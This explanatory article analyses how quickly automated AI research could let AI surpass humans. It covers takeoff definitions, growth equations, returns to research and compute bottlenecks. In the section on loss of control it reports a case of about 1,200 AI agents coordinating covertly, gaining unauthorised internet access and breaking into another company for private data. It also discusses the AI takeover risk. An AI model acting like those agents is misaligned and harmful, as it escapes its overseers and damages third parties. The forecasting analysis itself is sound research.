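# How fast AI could surpass humans once unconstrained, and how limits on its growth would change the outcome

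## What "free of constraints" and "surpassing humans" mean

AI systems now do much of the work of building their own successors. Many researchers expect this to make AI development faster than human researchers ever could, and expect AI then to surpass humans in ability, output or power. Estimates of how long this would take range from under a year to several decades, partly because people disagree about how research, chips and factories behave, and partly because they are timing different things.

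Forecasts of when AI will surpass humans depend heavily on what "surpassing" means. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND. The 69-year gap apparently arises because full automation requires employers to put the machines to work as well as developers to build them. Both dates are now outdated, since many forecasters have moved theirs much closer to the present. Definitions explain only part of the disagreement between forecasts, as Sarma and colleagues also found that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

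### Good's argument and Bostrom's speeds

The idea that humans might fall behind quickly goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that an "explosion" would follow once people could set a machine to designing a better machine. Most later writers quote the version in his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

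Good's reasoning implies that machine intelligence would increase, but not how quickly. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) tried to supply a timescale in *The Singularity*. He split the argument into steps: from AI at the level of an average human, to AI above the most intelligent human, to AI far above that. He stipulated that each later step would come "within decades" of the one before, and thought "within years" was also a reasonable guess. He qualified every step with "absent defeaters", by which he meant disasters, unwillingness or active prevention. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replied that the hypothesis rests on implausible assumptions about growth, an objection that applies to the speed of a singularity as much as to its possibility.

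In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "takeoff" to mean the transition from human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, he calls a takeoff "slow" if it lasts decades or centuries, "moderate" if it lasts months or years, and "fast" if it lasts minutes to days.

Later writers used Bostrom's terms for different durations. For Cotton-Barratt and Ord, a fast takeoff might last months, weeks or days, and a slow one years or decades. In the textbook chapter *Takeoff*, "slow" covers gradual improvement over months or years. A six-month takeoff is therefore moderate for Bostrom, fast for Cotton-Barratt and Ord, and slow in the textbook, so it is clearer to state the duration.

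Many writers have also narrowed the starting point of takeoff, which now usually means the period from when AI matches skilled humans *at AI research* to when it far surpasses all humans. The related term "timelines" refers to the time until a milestone is reached.

### When AI development counts as free

The meaning of "unconstrained" depends on which constraint is meant. Writers on the subject refer to at least three: the reliance of AI research on human labour, deliberate slowing, and human control of the systems. AI development could be free of any one of these while the other two remained.

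Human labour limits research whenever machines have to wait for people. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as reporting that Claude sessions are idle around 80% of the time, waiting for human input. Opinions differ on how much of the human share of the work has to disappear before the limit counts as gone. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point beyond which a system's own actions mainly drive its improvement. Ordinary tools are far from this point. In an example from *Superintelligence 6*, Google makes its search product 10% faster, but its staff spend only about 0.5% of their working hours searching, so the company's own work speeds up by about 0.05%.

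The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a stricter threshold, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes SAR as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than have the world's best human team without AI. The definition covers research as well as programming, because an AI that can replace every programmer may still choose poor experiments or misread their results. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a test in which agents tackled research questions from unpublished conference papers and the papers' human researchers graded the results. The agents could build the experimental machinery, but they did not change course when a line of work had plainly failed.

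Pistillo and colleagues go further, counting the handoff of AI research as complete only when AI agents develop their successors without human direction, execution, review or authorisation. The agents therefore need authority as well as ability. A company could own a SAR, and so no longer need human researchers, but still require a person to approve every large training run. The handoff would then be incomplete. The time between reaching a SAR and completing the handoff depends on what the company decides, so it can't be determined by measuring AI ability.

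The absence of deliberate slowing is a different kind of starting point because it may hold for years and no event marks its beginning. Lifland and colleagues' forecasts assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Such forecasts count from the day of publication, so the interval includes the years before automation. If governments imposed a pause and later lifted it, the count would presumably restart then, with whatever chips and ideas had accumulated during the pause.

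Many people take an "unconstrained" AI to be one free from human control. Pistillo and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which humans, temporarily or permanently, no longer control an AI system and its impacts. This can happen long before AI surpasses humans. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 case involving roughly 1,200 AI agents inside OpenAI. The company had set them to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, to obtain private information. The agents had escaped human control in a limited sense, but humans still did most of what matters in the world. An escape is therefore little evidence of how soon AI will surpass humans, unless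 we also know how capable the escaped systems are and whether they can obtain the means to improve.

### When AI counts as having surpassed humans

The end of the interval is just as unsettled. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things that people may be timing, from the development of a particular capability through effects in the physical world to visible AI takeover and human extinction. Most of the debate is about ability, output or power.

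The usual marker for ability is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which Lifland and colleagues define as AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. In practice they mean cognitive work, and they equate TED-AI with AI that can automate all white-collar jobs. Superintelligence is a higher bar, AI *much* better than the best humans at almost everything, but definitions of it vary widely. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional. Chalmers set the bar at AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, predicts "superintelligence by 2030" and explains that he means AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which is close to TED-AI. His date therefore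 refers to a different event from a forecast that uses Chalmers's definition.

AI's total output depends on how many copies run as well as how skilled each one is. An AI no better than a good researcher could outproduce all human researchers if enough copies ran at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI reaches expert level at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. In AI research, then, AI could overtake humans in output almost as soon as it matches them in skill. Overtaking them across the whole economy is harder because so much of what humans produce is physical. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest an alternative endpoint for takeoff in which AI does almost all economically productive work. Reaching it would take machines, buildings and customers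 as well as intelligence.

Power means the ability to overpower human institutions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes the risk of AI takeover as the risk that advanced AI is both misaligned (has aims its makers did not intend) and able to overpower humanity. A system might have that ability and never use it, so ability alone is not takeover. AI might also gain the ability before it reaches TED-AI. Chan and colleagues expect that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as hacking long before it does so generally. An advantage in the right field might be enough, but it might also fall well short if people still control armies and power stations. People might not notice when they pass what Mowshowitz calls the "Point of No Return", which comes before visible takeover and after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

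Three starts and three ends give nine possible intervals, but only a few are regularly discussed. Specialists who discuss takeoff speed mostly mean the time from SAR to superintelligence or, like Patel, from AI that matches the best AI researchers to AI that matches the best experts in every field. Published timelines mostly run from today to SAR or TED-AI and assume that nobody slows development. Popular discussion is often about a third interval, from AI escaping human control to AI holding power over humans. An estimate for one interval can't be used for another, because a takeoff that lasts one year could still be ten years away.

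### Natural limits and chosen limits

None of these starting points removes every limit. A research programme with no human staff, regulator or overseer would still need chips, which come from factories that take years to build. Developers use *compute*, the computing power of AI chips, to train models, run them and test research ideas. Better software can get more out of the same compute, so forecasters track *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a developer doubles its training compute and also finds methods that need half as much for the same result, its effective compute quadruples.

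Chan and colleagues describe several other natural limits. After 2028, the stock of internet text will probably grow too slowly to sustain even today's pace of AI improvement, though models can learn from data they generate themselves where a computer can check the answers. Training a leading model can take three months or more. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and discoveries tend to get harder as researchers use up the easy ones.

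Other limits are ones people choose to impose. A *deployment limit* restricts who may use a finished model, where, or for what. A *growth limit* restricts making AI more capable or more numerous. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) mentions several possible growth limits, including a cap on capability gains per month, enforced pauses at set capability levels, and bans on certain methods of AI self-improvement. Chan and colleagues also propose conditions for continued deployment, such as adequate monitoring of automated research.

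These limits don't sort cleanly into two classes. Chalmers made a similar distinction between motivational defeaters (nobody wants to go on) and situational ones (circumstances prevent it), and he acknowledged that resource limits make it hard to tell a blocked capacity from a missing one. A chip shortage can be natural, when factories can't keep up, or chosen, when a government caps purchases, and a training run slows equally in both cases. A rule that a human must approve each experiment may look like oversight, but it also limits growth because it makes each experiment depend on human labour. In practice, the classes differ in who can remove the limits. A legislature can quickly repeal a cap, but more money and intelligence can only somewhat shorten the time it takes to build a chip factory.

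### From 1% to parity

The interval depends strongly on the pattern of growth. If AI systems produce 1% as much AI research as all human researchers together, and the human total stays fixed, parity requires a hundredfold increase in AI output. That takes about 6.6 doublings. Six would bring AI to 64% of the human total, and seven would bring it to 128%.

The remaining factor is the *doubling time*, the time a growing quantity takes to double. Parity arrives after about 6.6 years if the doubling time stays at one year, or 3.3 years if it stays at six months. If instead the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before (12 months, then 9.6, then about 7.7), parity arrives after just under 4 years. The first six doublings take 3.7 years in total, and parity comes roughly two-thirds of the way through the seventh, which would take only about three months.

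| Doubling pattern | From 1% of human output to parity | From parity to 100 times human output |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | 6.6 years | 6.6 years |
| Every six months | 3.3 years | 3.3 years |
| First takes a year, each later one 20% less | 3.9 years | about 11 months |

The last column shows how much the disputed choice of end point matters. With steady yearly doubling, AI produces a hundred times the human total 6.6 years after it reaches parity. With shrinking doubling times, the gap is less than a year, so the choice matters much less.

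The two patterns would be hard to tell apart in early data. After two years, yearly doubling gives 4% of the human total and the accelerating pattern gives about 5%, and a measurement of research output could easily be off by more than that difference. By the end of the third year the figures are 8% and 17%, but by then the accelerating pattern is less than a year from parity.

Taken literally, the accelerating pattern fits infinitely many doublings into five years, which no physical process does. Ord points out that such growth requires the time from one AI generation to the next to shrink towards zero, and he expects something to stop it from shrinking that far. The 20% is also an arbitrary figure chosen for the example. Whether real doubling times would shrink at all depends on how much extra research each AI improvement makes possible and how much harder the next improvement is to find.

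## How AI research could speed itself up

In the *research feedback loop*, better AI does more AI research and so produces still better AI. But each discovery uses up one of the easier ideas, which makes the next improvement harder to find. The loop accelerates only if the additional research speeds up progress more than the loss of easier ideas slows it.

The loop is easiest to follow when AI research needs no human labour and the number of chips stays fixed. Suppose a company's automated researchers find a way to run their own model with half the computation. The company can then run twice as many copies on the same chips. If those copies find another improvement of the same size, the company will have four times as many researchers as it started with. It could also use the savings to train a more capable model, which would do better research. If the loop is strong enough to keep progress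 speeding up on fixed compute, specialists call it a *software intelligence explosion*.

Software gains can speed up research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Chan and colleagues estimate that, under full automation, even today's pace of efficiency improvement would expand the automated workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

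### The growth equation

Most models of the loop borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research improves technology across an economy:

dA/dt = c · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of AI software, L is the amount of research labour, and dA/dt is the speed at which software improves. The constant c only sets the units.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually set it lower, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts and get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a workforce of fixed size adds the same absolute amount to A every month, so A grows by a smaller percentage each time.

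While humans do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, L becomes proportional to A, because doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the same chips can run. The percentage growth rate of software is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Doublings get shorter if λ is larger than β and longer if it is smaller. If the two are equal, growth is exponential.

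The ratio λ/β, called the *returns to research* or r, is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of total research effort to date. If r is 1.2, a doubling of total effort produces 1.2 doublings of software, and so 2.3 times as much research labour. The next round requires only twice as much effort, so it takes less time. If r is 0.7, the same doubling of effort produces only 1.6 times as much labour, so the next round takes more time. AI still improves AI, but at a falling percentage rate.

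### Ten doublings

Suppose that the first doubling takes three months and β is 1. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 26 days | 17 months |
| 1 | the same | 3 months | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 23% longer | 19 months | 91 months |

A small difference in r matters so much because it compounds. A 13% cut in doubling time barely affects the second doubling, but by the tenth it has applied nine times. Twenty doublings would take 22 months if r stayed at 1.2, five years if it stayed at 1, and 68 years if it stayed at 0.7.

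But r alone gives only the direction of the change. The strength of the change depends on the sizes of λ and β, and a β of 1 makes it strong. The median values in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a simulation study from the research organisation Forethought, correspond to a β of 0.25, which changes the three totals for ten doublings to 26, 30 and 38 months. An r slightly above 1 can therefore produce growth that for years is hard to distinguish from a steady exponential.

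### How researchers estimate r

In principle, r is simple to measure. If the efficiency of AI software doubled 14 times while the research workforce doubled 10 times, r was 1.4. The research group Epoch AI found roughly this value for computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) makes similar estimates for three branches of AI, using the number of published papers as a stand-in for research labour. The central estimates run from about 1.2 to 1.9, with wide 90% ranges of 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the language-model range lies wholly above 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists these estimates alongside an earlier one of 0.83 from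 computer chess.

Counting papers is a crude way to measure research, because a count of language papers misses some of the work behind language models, such as the computer vision research that inspired their "residual connections". Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, spending on compute about 3.7-fold, and the training efficiency of language models about threefold. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight and staff the rest, r is about 0.95. Switching from papers to company inputs thus halves the estimate for language models and moves it from well above the threshold to just below it.

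The historical figures may also be a poor guide to a future with fixed chips. Compute grew quickly throughout the period, and Chan and colleagues point out that some of the apparent software progress may have depended on that growth, which would make the estimates too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, which would make them too low. And economists have tested the equation on inputs that grow by a few per cent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply them many times over.

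Eth and Davidson put the case for an explosion in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They divided the pace of software progress in several fields by the growth of research inputs, obtained values of r between 1 and 4, and concluded that software alone could plausibly sustain an acceleration. Forethought built on their work and settled on a median of 1.2, and the route to that figure shows how much judgement it contains:

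- The starting point is Epoch AI's 1.4 for computer vision.
- Better training makes models more capable as well as cheaper, and Forethought guesses that this doubles the figure, to 2.8.
- Improvements made after the main training run raise it to 4.
- Fixed compute for experiments lowers it to 3.
- Researchers have so far had ever larger computers on which to try new methods, and losing that advantage lowers it to 1.7.
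- Ideas will have become harder to find by the time AI takes over the research, which lowers it to 1.2.

The final estimate is only 0.2 away from the value for steady growth, and each of the five adjustments changes the estimate by more than that. Forethought uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both a feedback loop that dies out and one that accelerates sharply.

Even if r were known, the speed of an explosion would be uncertain. Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's central estimates to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they calculated that AI progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, while economists usually assume it less than doubles it. With the same r and a λ of 0.6, the value Forethought uses to account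 for duplicated effort, reaching the tenfold pace would take about three years and a million-fold improvement in software.

All these calculations depend on the loop running without new bottlenecks. Ho and Whitfill think a shortage of compute for experiments could by itself cut all their estimates to below 1. They doubt that more statistical analysis of historical data will settle the matter and would prefer experiments, such as randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing what they discover.

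### Davidson's model of 2023

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), written for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), presents an earlier and broader model in which software, chips and spending all grow together, rather than compute being held fixed. Its definition of takeoff also starts earlier than most, running from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

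Davidson's best guess was that training the more capable AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the less capable one, though anything from 10 times to 100 million times seemed plausible. Davidson then estimated how quickly developers would close that gap. With human effort alone, the detailed model gave about 12 years. Letting AI take over a growing share of the research and of the wider economy cut this to about five. When Davidson ran the model many times with different inputs, the median was about three years.

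The simulation gave about a 15% chance of a takeoff shorter than one year and a little over 60% for one shorter than five years. The short takeoffs came mostly from simulation runs where the distance was small and developers could cover much of it just by devoting more of the world's chips to a single training run. Davidson then adjusted the results by eye for what the model left out, and ended with a 20% chance of a takeoff shorter than 0.8 years, a median of three years, and a 20% chance of more than ten years.

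Davidson guessed that AI would take less than a year to go from matching human professionals at nearly all cognitive tasks to superintelligence. Davidson reasoned that AI at the human level would multiply the research effort on software more than tenfold, and that software efficiency was already doubling about once a year.

Later work examined this last step more closely. Eth and Davidson asked whether software could keep accelerating without more chips. Forethought's study, which Davidson wrote with Thomas Houlden, added estimates of the initial jump in speed and of how far software can improve before reaching a limit. It also assumed much faster progress at the outset, with software doubling every three months. Part of that change comes from using a different unit. Forethought starts from evidence that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months and shortens this to six months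 to include improvements made to models after training. It then shortens the figure to three months because a more capable researcher is worth more than an extra copy of the old one.

### Forethought's simulation

Forethought starts the clock when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research labour therefore jumps 900-fold. From then on chips stay fixed and nobody pauses the work to check its safety or to understand it, so AI research is free of both human labour and deliberate slowing. Each run of the simulation draws four inputs at random from these ranges:

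| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings of pace for each doubling of parallel labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A 900-fold increase in labour makes software progress only about eight times as fast because the new researchers duplicate work and share the same chips for experiments. Five AI researchers surveyed estimated that overall progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, and their average answer implies a speed-up of about 10 times for software. When they estimated each source of speed-up separately, their answers implied 28 times. A calculation based on researchers' views about working with less compute gave 21 times, and a simple economic model gave 15. Forethought chose a lower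 median, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements.

The estimate of how far software can improve is even rougher. A human brain performs perhaps 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning, and Forethought assumes that training the first fully automated researchers will take 10^28, so matching the brain's efficiency would be a 10,000-fold improvement. Forethought guesses that cleaner data, faster communication and freedom from biology could make a learning system between 10,000 and 10 billion times more efficient than the brain. In the simulation, r falls steadily towards zero as software approaches this limit. A run that starts at the median of 1.2 drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, so a typical explosion speeds up for a while and then slows down.

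In about 60% of Forethought's runs, AI makes at least three years of ordinary progress in one year, and in about 20% it makes at least ten. The *pace multiplier* is how many times faster overall AI progress runs than at an earlier reference rate, so these results suggest that a year with a multiplier above 3 is likely and a year with one above 10 is possible. Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely stay on topic, to the first version of ChatGPT.

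Forethought considers a multiplier of 30 unattainable without a new paradigm. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so 30 years of progress would require a 10^30-fold improvement in software. The highest limit in the simulation is 10^16. A fundamentally different kind of AI might progress without such gains in effective compute, but the simulation cannot represent one.

The feedback loop seems to have little effect on the result for a full year. Software accounts for about half of recent progress, so with chips fixed it has to improve six times as fast as usual to give a multiplier of 3, and twenty times as fast to give a multiplier of 10. The range chosen for the *initial* speed-up already implies a 60% chance of the first and a 17% chance of the second, close to the simulation's unrounded results of 57% and 18%. Over a year, the runs that accelerate and the runs that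 slow down apparently cancel out, so the headline figures mostly reflect a judgement about how much 900 times the labour would help.

The loop matters more for short bursts of progress. About 40% of runs fit three years of progress into four months. That requires software to improve 18 times as fast as usual, and only about 21% of runs start at that speed.

Forethought also tested what happens if companies must retrain their models from scratch as progress speeds up. In this version, companies use some of each software gain to shorten the training run, which has to halve in length every time the pace of progress doubles. The results hardly changed, but this version assumes that training can keep getting shorter for as long as progress accelerates.

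### A minimum time for each generation

If r stayed at 1.2 in the example above, the first ten doublings would take 17 months, and infinitely many more would follow in the next six months. Forethought's limit on software rules this out. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* focuses instead on the *generation time*, which is how long it takes to go once round the loop. Its central question is how short that time can get.

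Generation time differs from doubling time. If every generation takes six months but each brings a bigger improvement than the last, the doubling time keeps shrinking while the generation time stays the same. Growth is then faster than exponential, but it can't become infinite by any particular date, because only a finite number of generations fit into the time available. Ord proves that even if generation times shrink towards zero, growth can't become infinite by a particular date unless they shrink so quickly that they add up to a finite total.

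A toy model from 1985 by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff meets this condition. Automated researchers double the speed of computers in two years. Running on the faster computers, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, so that the infinite series of doublings finishes after four years. Ord argues that in reality each kind of loop has a minimum length. Replacing today's most advanced chip-making technology takes decades, and improving a model's main training process takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but these tools contribute so little to its research ability that the gains would soon run out.

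If each generation of AI takes some minimum time to develop and improves on the last by a similar percentage, progress is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. As automation shortens each generation, growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but much faster than at first. It then levels off as AI approaches the limits of the technology.

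Suppose that each generation doubles the efficiency of the software, r is 1.2, and the first doubling takes three months. If no generation can take less than a month, this floor has no effect until the ninth doubling. Ten doublings still take about 17 months, and twenty take 27 months instead of the 22 they would take without a floor. After that, software improves about 4,000-fold a year. With a floor of three months, however, the same loop would never accelerate. A low floor would therefore do little to delay the point where AI surpasses humans, while a high one could prevent the explosion unless later generations brought larger improvements.

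### Many weak researchers and one strong one

Another weakness of the growth equation is that it includes the number of researchers but not their ability. Ord says that models of this kind describe a "labour explosion", in which AI becomes more numerous, but do not model the growth of intelligence itself. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little impact on the world.

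Tadepalli makes the same point using people as an example. If research labour is a single quantity, some number of first-year computer science students must be able to do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides research into many tasks that depend on one another. AI can then improve in *capability*, the share of research tasks it can do at all, and in *efficiency*, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

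Neither capability nor efficiency can make up for a lack of the other. If AI becomes very efficient at half of the tasks and can't do the rest, the remaining human work limits research. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how far one task can substitute for another, research output could then never exceed about six times what the humans would manage alone, however many copies of the AI were running. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times. Capability without efficiency also falls short, because the company has to spread the same automated workforce over more and more kinds of work.

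A software intelligence explosion therefore needs two separate returns to research, one for capability and one for efficiency, to be above 1. The lower return determines the long-run pace. Tadepalli estimated the return for capability at 3.45, based on the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. The return for efficiency was only 1.07. When Tadepalli varied the inputs across the published evidence, both returns were above 1 in 49% of simulated cases, and efficiency had the lower return in 80%.

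Tadepalli points out that the 49% depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so it is not a forecast. The result depends heavily on one poorly measured input, which is how fast AI becomes more efficient to run or train at a fixed level of performance. Estimates range from about 9% a year, counting only gains that don't depend on the scale of training, to more than threefold a year. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85% of cases in the fastest fifth.

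This casts some doubt on Forethought's estimate of r, which Forethought doubled at one step because better training also makes models more capable. In Tadepalli's model, being able to do new tasks can't make up for slow progress in efficiency. But Tadepalli counts doing a familiar task *better* as a gain in efficiency, so some of Forethought's adjustment is presumably still justified.

The two models also apply to different stages. Forethought's model starts when AI can do all the research, while Tadepalli's always leaves humans some tasks, though a shrinking share. Tadepalli acknowledges that full automation would need a different model, and that this one leaves out an explosion driven by AI with better research judgement than any human. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute that researchers need to test their ideas, so an explosion could fail for lack of chips even if both conditions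 held.

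## What computing power, data and time do to that feedback

AI researchers seldom know in advance which ideas will work, so they train models, compare the results and discard most of what they tried. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs, and the other 90% for experiments and other runs that never reached the public. Once AI can do the research, a company can add researchers by running more copies, but it can't add chips for their experiments nearly as fast.

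Cunningham and colleagues treat the research feedback loop as a chain of links. Each link has an *elasticity*, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%. If 1% more efficient software makes AI 0.8% more capable, and 1% more capable AI speeds up research by 0.5%, the whole chain has an elasticity of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The loop accelerates only if that number exceeds β, the exponent for how quickly ideas get harder to find. A shortage of chips, data or time lowers the elasticity of one of the links, and because the elasticities multiply, a single one near zero is enough to stop the acceleration.

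### Two formulas for labour and compute

How much a shortage of experiments would matter depends on how well researchers can make up for it by thinking harder. Economists have two standard formulas for this. The simpler one, *Cobb–Douglas*, is

research output = labour^a × compute^b

where a and b usually add up to 1. If both are 0.5, four times as many researchers produce twice as much research on the same chips, and sixteen times as many produce four times as much. More labour always helps, though each addition helps less.

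With compute fixed, only labour contributes to the feedback loop. The condition in Whitfill and Wu (2025), *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, then amounts to requiring that r, the returns to research, exceed 1/a instead of 1, where a is labour's exponent. Ho and Whitfill gave compute a weight of two-thirds, which leaves a third for labour and raises the threshold to 3, well above all their central estimates. Forethought cut its estimate of r by only a quarter to allow for fixed experiment compute. A two-thirds cut would have made its final figure about 0.5 instead of 1.2.

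The second formula, *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES), allows for inputs that replace each other less easily:

research output = [α × compute^ρ + (1 − α) × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight on compute, and ρ (rho) describes how well one input can replace the other. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas. If ρ is negative, research needs both inputs, and whichever stays fixed caps output.

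Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives an example with equal weights and a ρ of −0.2. If today's compute and labour both equal 1, output is also 1. As labour grows and compute stays fixed, labour^(−0.2) shrinks to 0.63 for ten times the labour, 0.25 for a thousand times, and practically nothing for an unlimited supply. Output then approaches 0.5^(1/−0.2), or 0.5^(−5), which is 32, so unlimited researchers could make software progress at most 32 times as fast.

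| Labour, compared with today | Pace under Cobb–Douglas | Pace under CES, ρ = −0.2 | Pace under CES, ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.8 times | 2.4 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 6 times | 3.9 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 10 times | 4.9 times |
| 1 million times | 1,000 times | 24 times | 5.6 times |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 32 times | 5.7 times |

All these figures assume equal weights. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, a ρ of −0.2 gives a ceiling of only 7.6.

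Even a low ceiling allows a burst of fast progress, but the acceleration can't continue. Near the ceiling, extra researchers add almost nothing, and progress slows as ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu show that if researchers are a poor substitute for computing power, software progress alone can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances. In that case, a fixed human workforce could also set off an explosion, which they consider fairly implausible.

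### Measuring how well labour replaces experiments

Economists' estimates of ρ in other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which correspond to ceilings between roughly 2 and 100. Researchers at Epoch AI used a value for American manufacturing, about −0.4, as an example and argued that complementarity this strong would make an explosion stop early.

Forethought doubts that AI research resembles a factory in this respect. The ratio of labour to capital typically varies only about twofold in such studies, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. The median guess among eight AI researchers was that a company would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Over longer periods, the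 estimates of ρ move towards 0, perhaps because firms reorganise around whatever has become plentiful. Reorganising can take a firm years, but Forethought thinks fast AI researchers might do it in days or weeks.

Forethought also finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and it puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. This judgement is informed by conversations with AI researchers about what abundant labour could do, such as stopping failing experiments early or testing ideas at a smaller scale. Forethought acknowledges that a sceptic could accept the lower ceiling. It also expects the choice of ρ in this range to matter little in the early stages, which seems too optimistic. With a thousand times today's labour, about the jump that starts Forethought's simulation, a ρ of −0.2 cuts the pace to a third of the Cobb–Douglas figure.

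Whitfill and Wu tried to measure directly how well labour and compute substitute for each other in AI research. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff, wages, compute and the price of compute. If labour and compute are good substitutes, a company will spend a growing share of its budget on whichever becomes cheaper. If it can't do without either, it will spend a growing share on whichever becomes more expensive. They measure substitution with σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ), and output has a ceiling if σ is below 1.

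Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies shifted their spending towards it. That gives a σ of 2.58, which means labour and compute replace each other easily. Whitfill and Wu then repeated the analysis with experiments close in size to the largest training runs in place of raw compute. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages, because training runs grew so quickly, yet the companies spent a larger share on them. The estimate of σ dropped to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

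The data are too weak to show which of these results is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This holds the number of large experiments constant, even though that number is one of the inputs in the second analysis. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. An error of the same size every year would not matter, but a ratio that changed over time could distort both results. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

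### Whether experiments must grow with the largest models

The two estimates differ so widely because they make different assumptions about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If they can, a company that doubles the efficiency of its software can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. Labour and experiments then grow together, and the ceiling disappears. But if a useful experiment takes 1% of the compute of the largest training run, a research budget equal to one such run allows 100 experiments, however efficient the software becomes.

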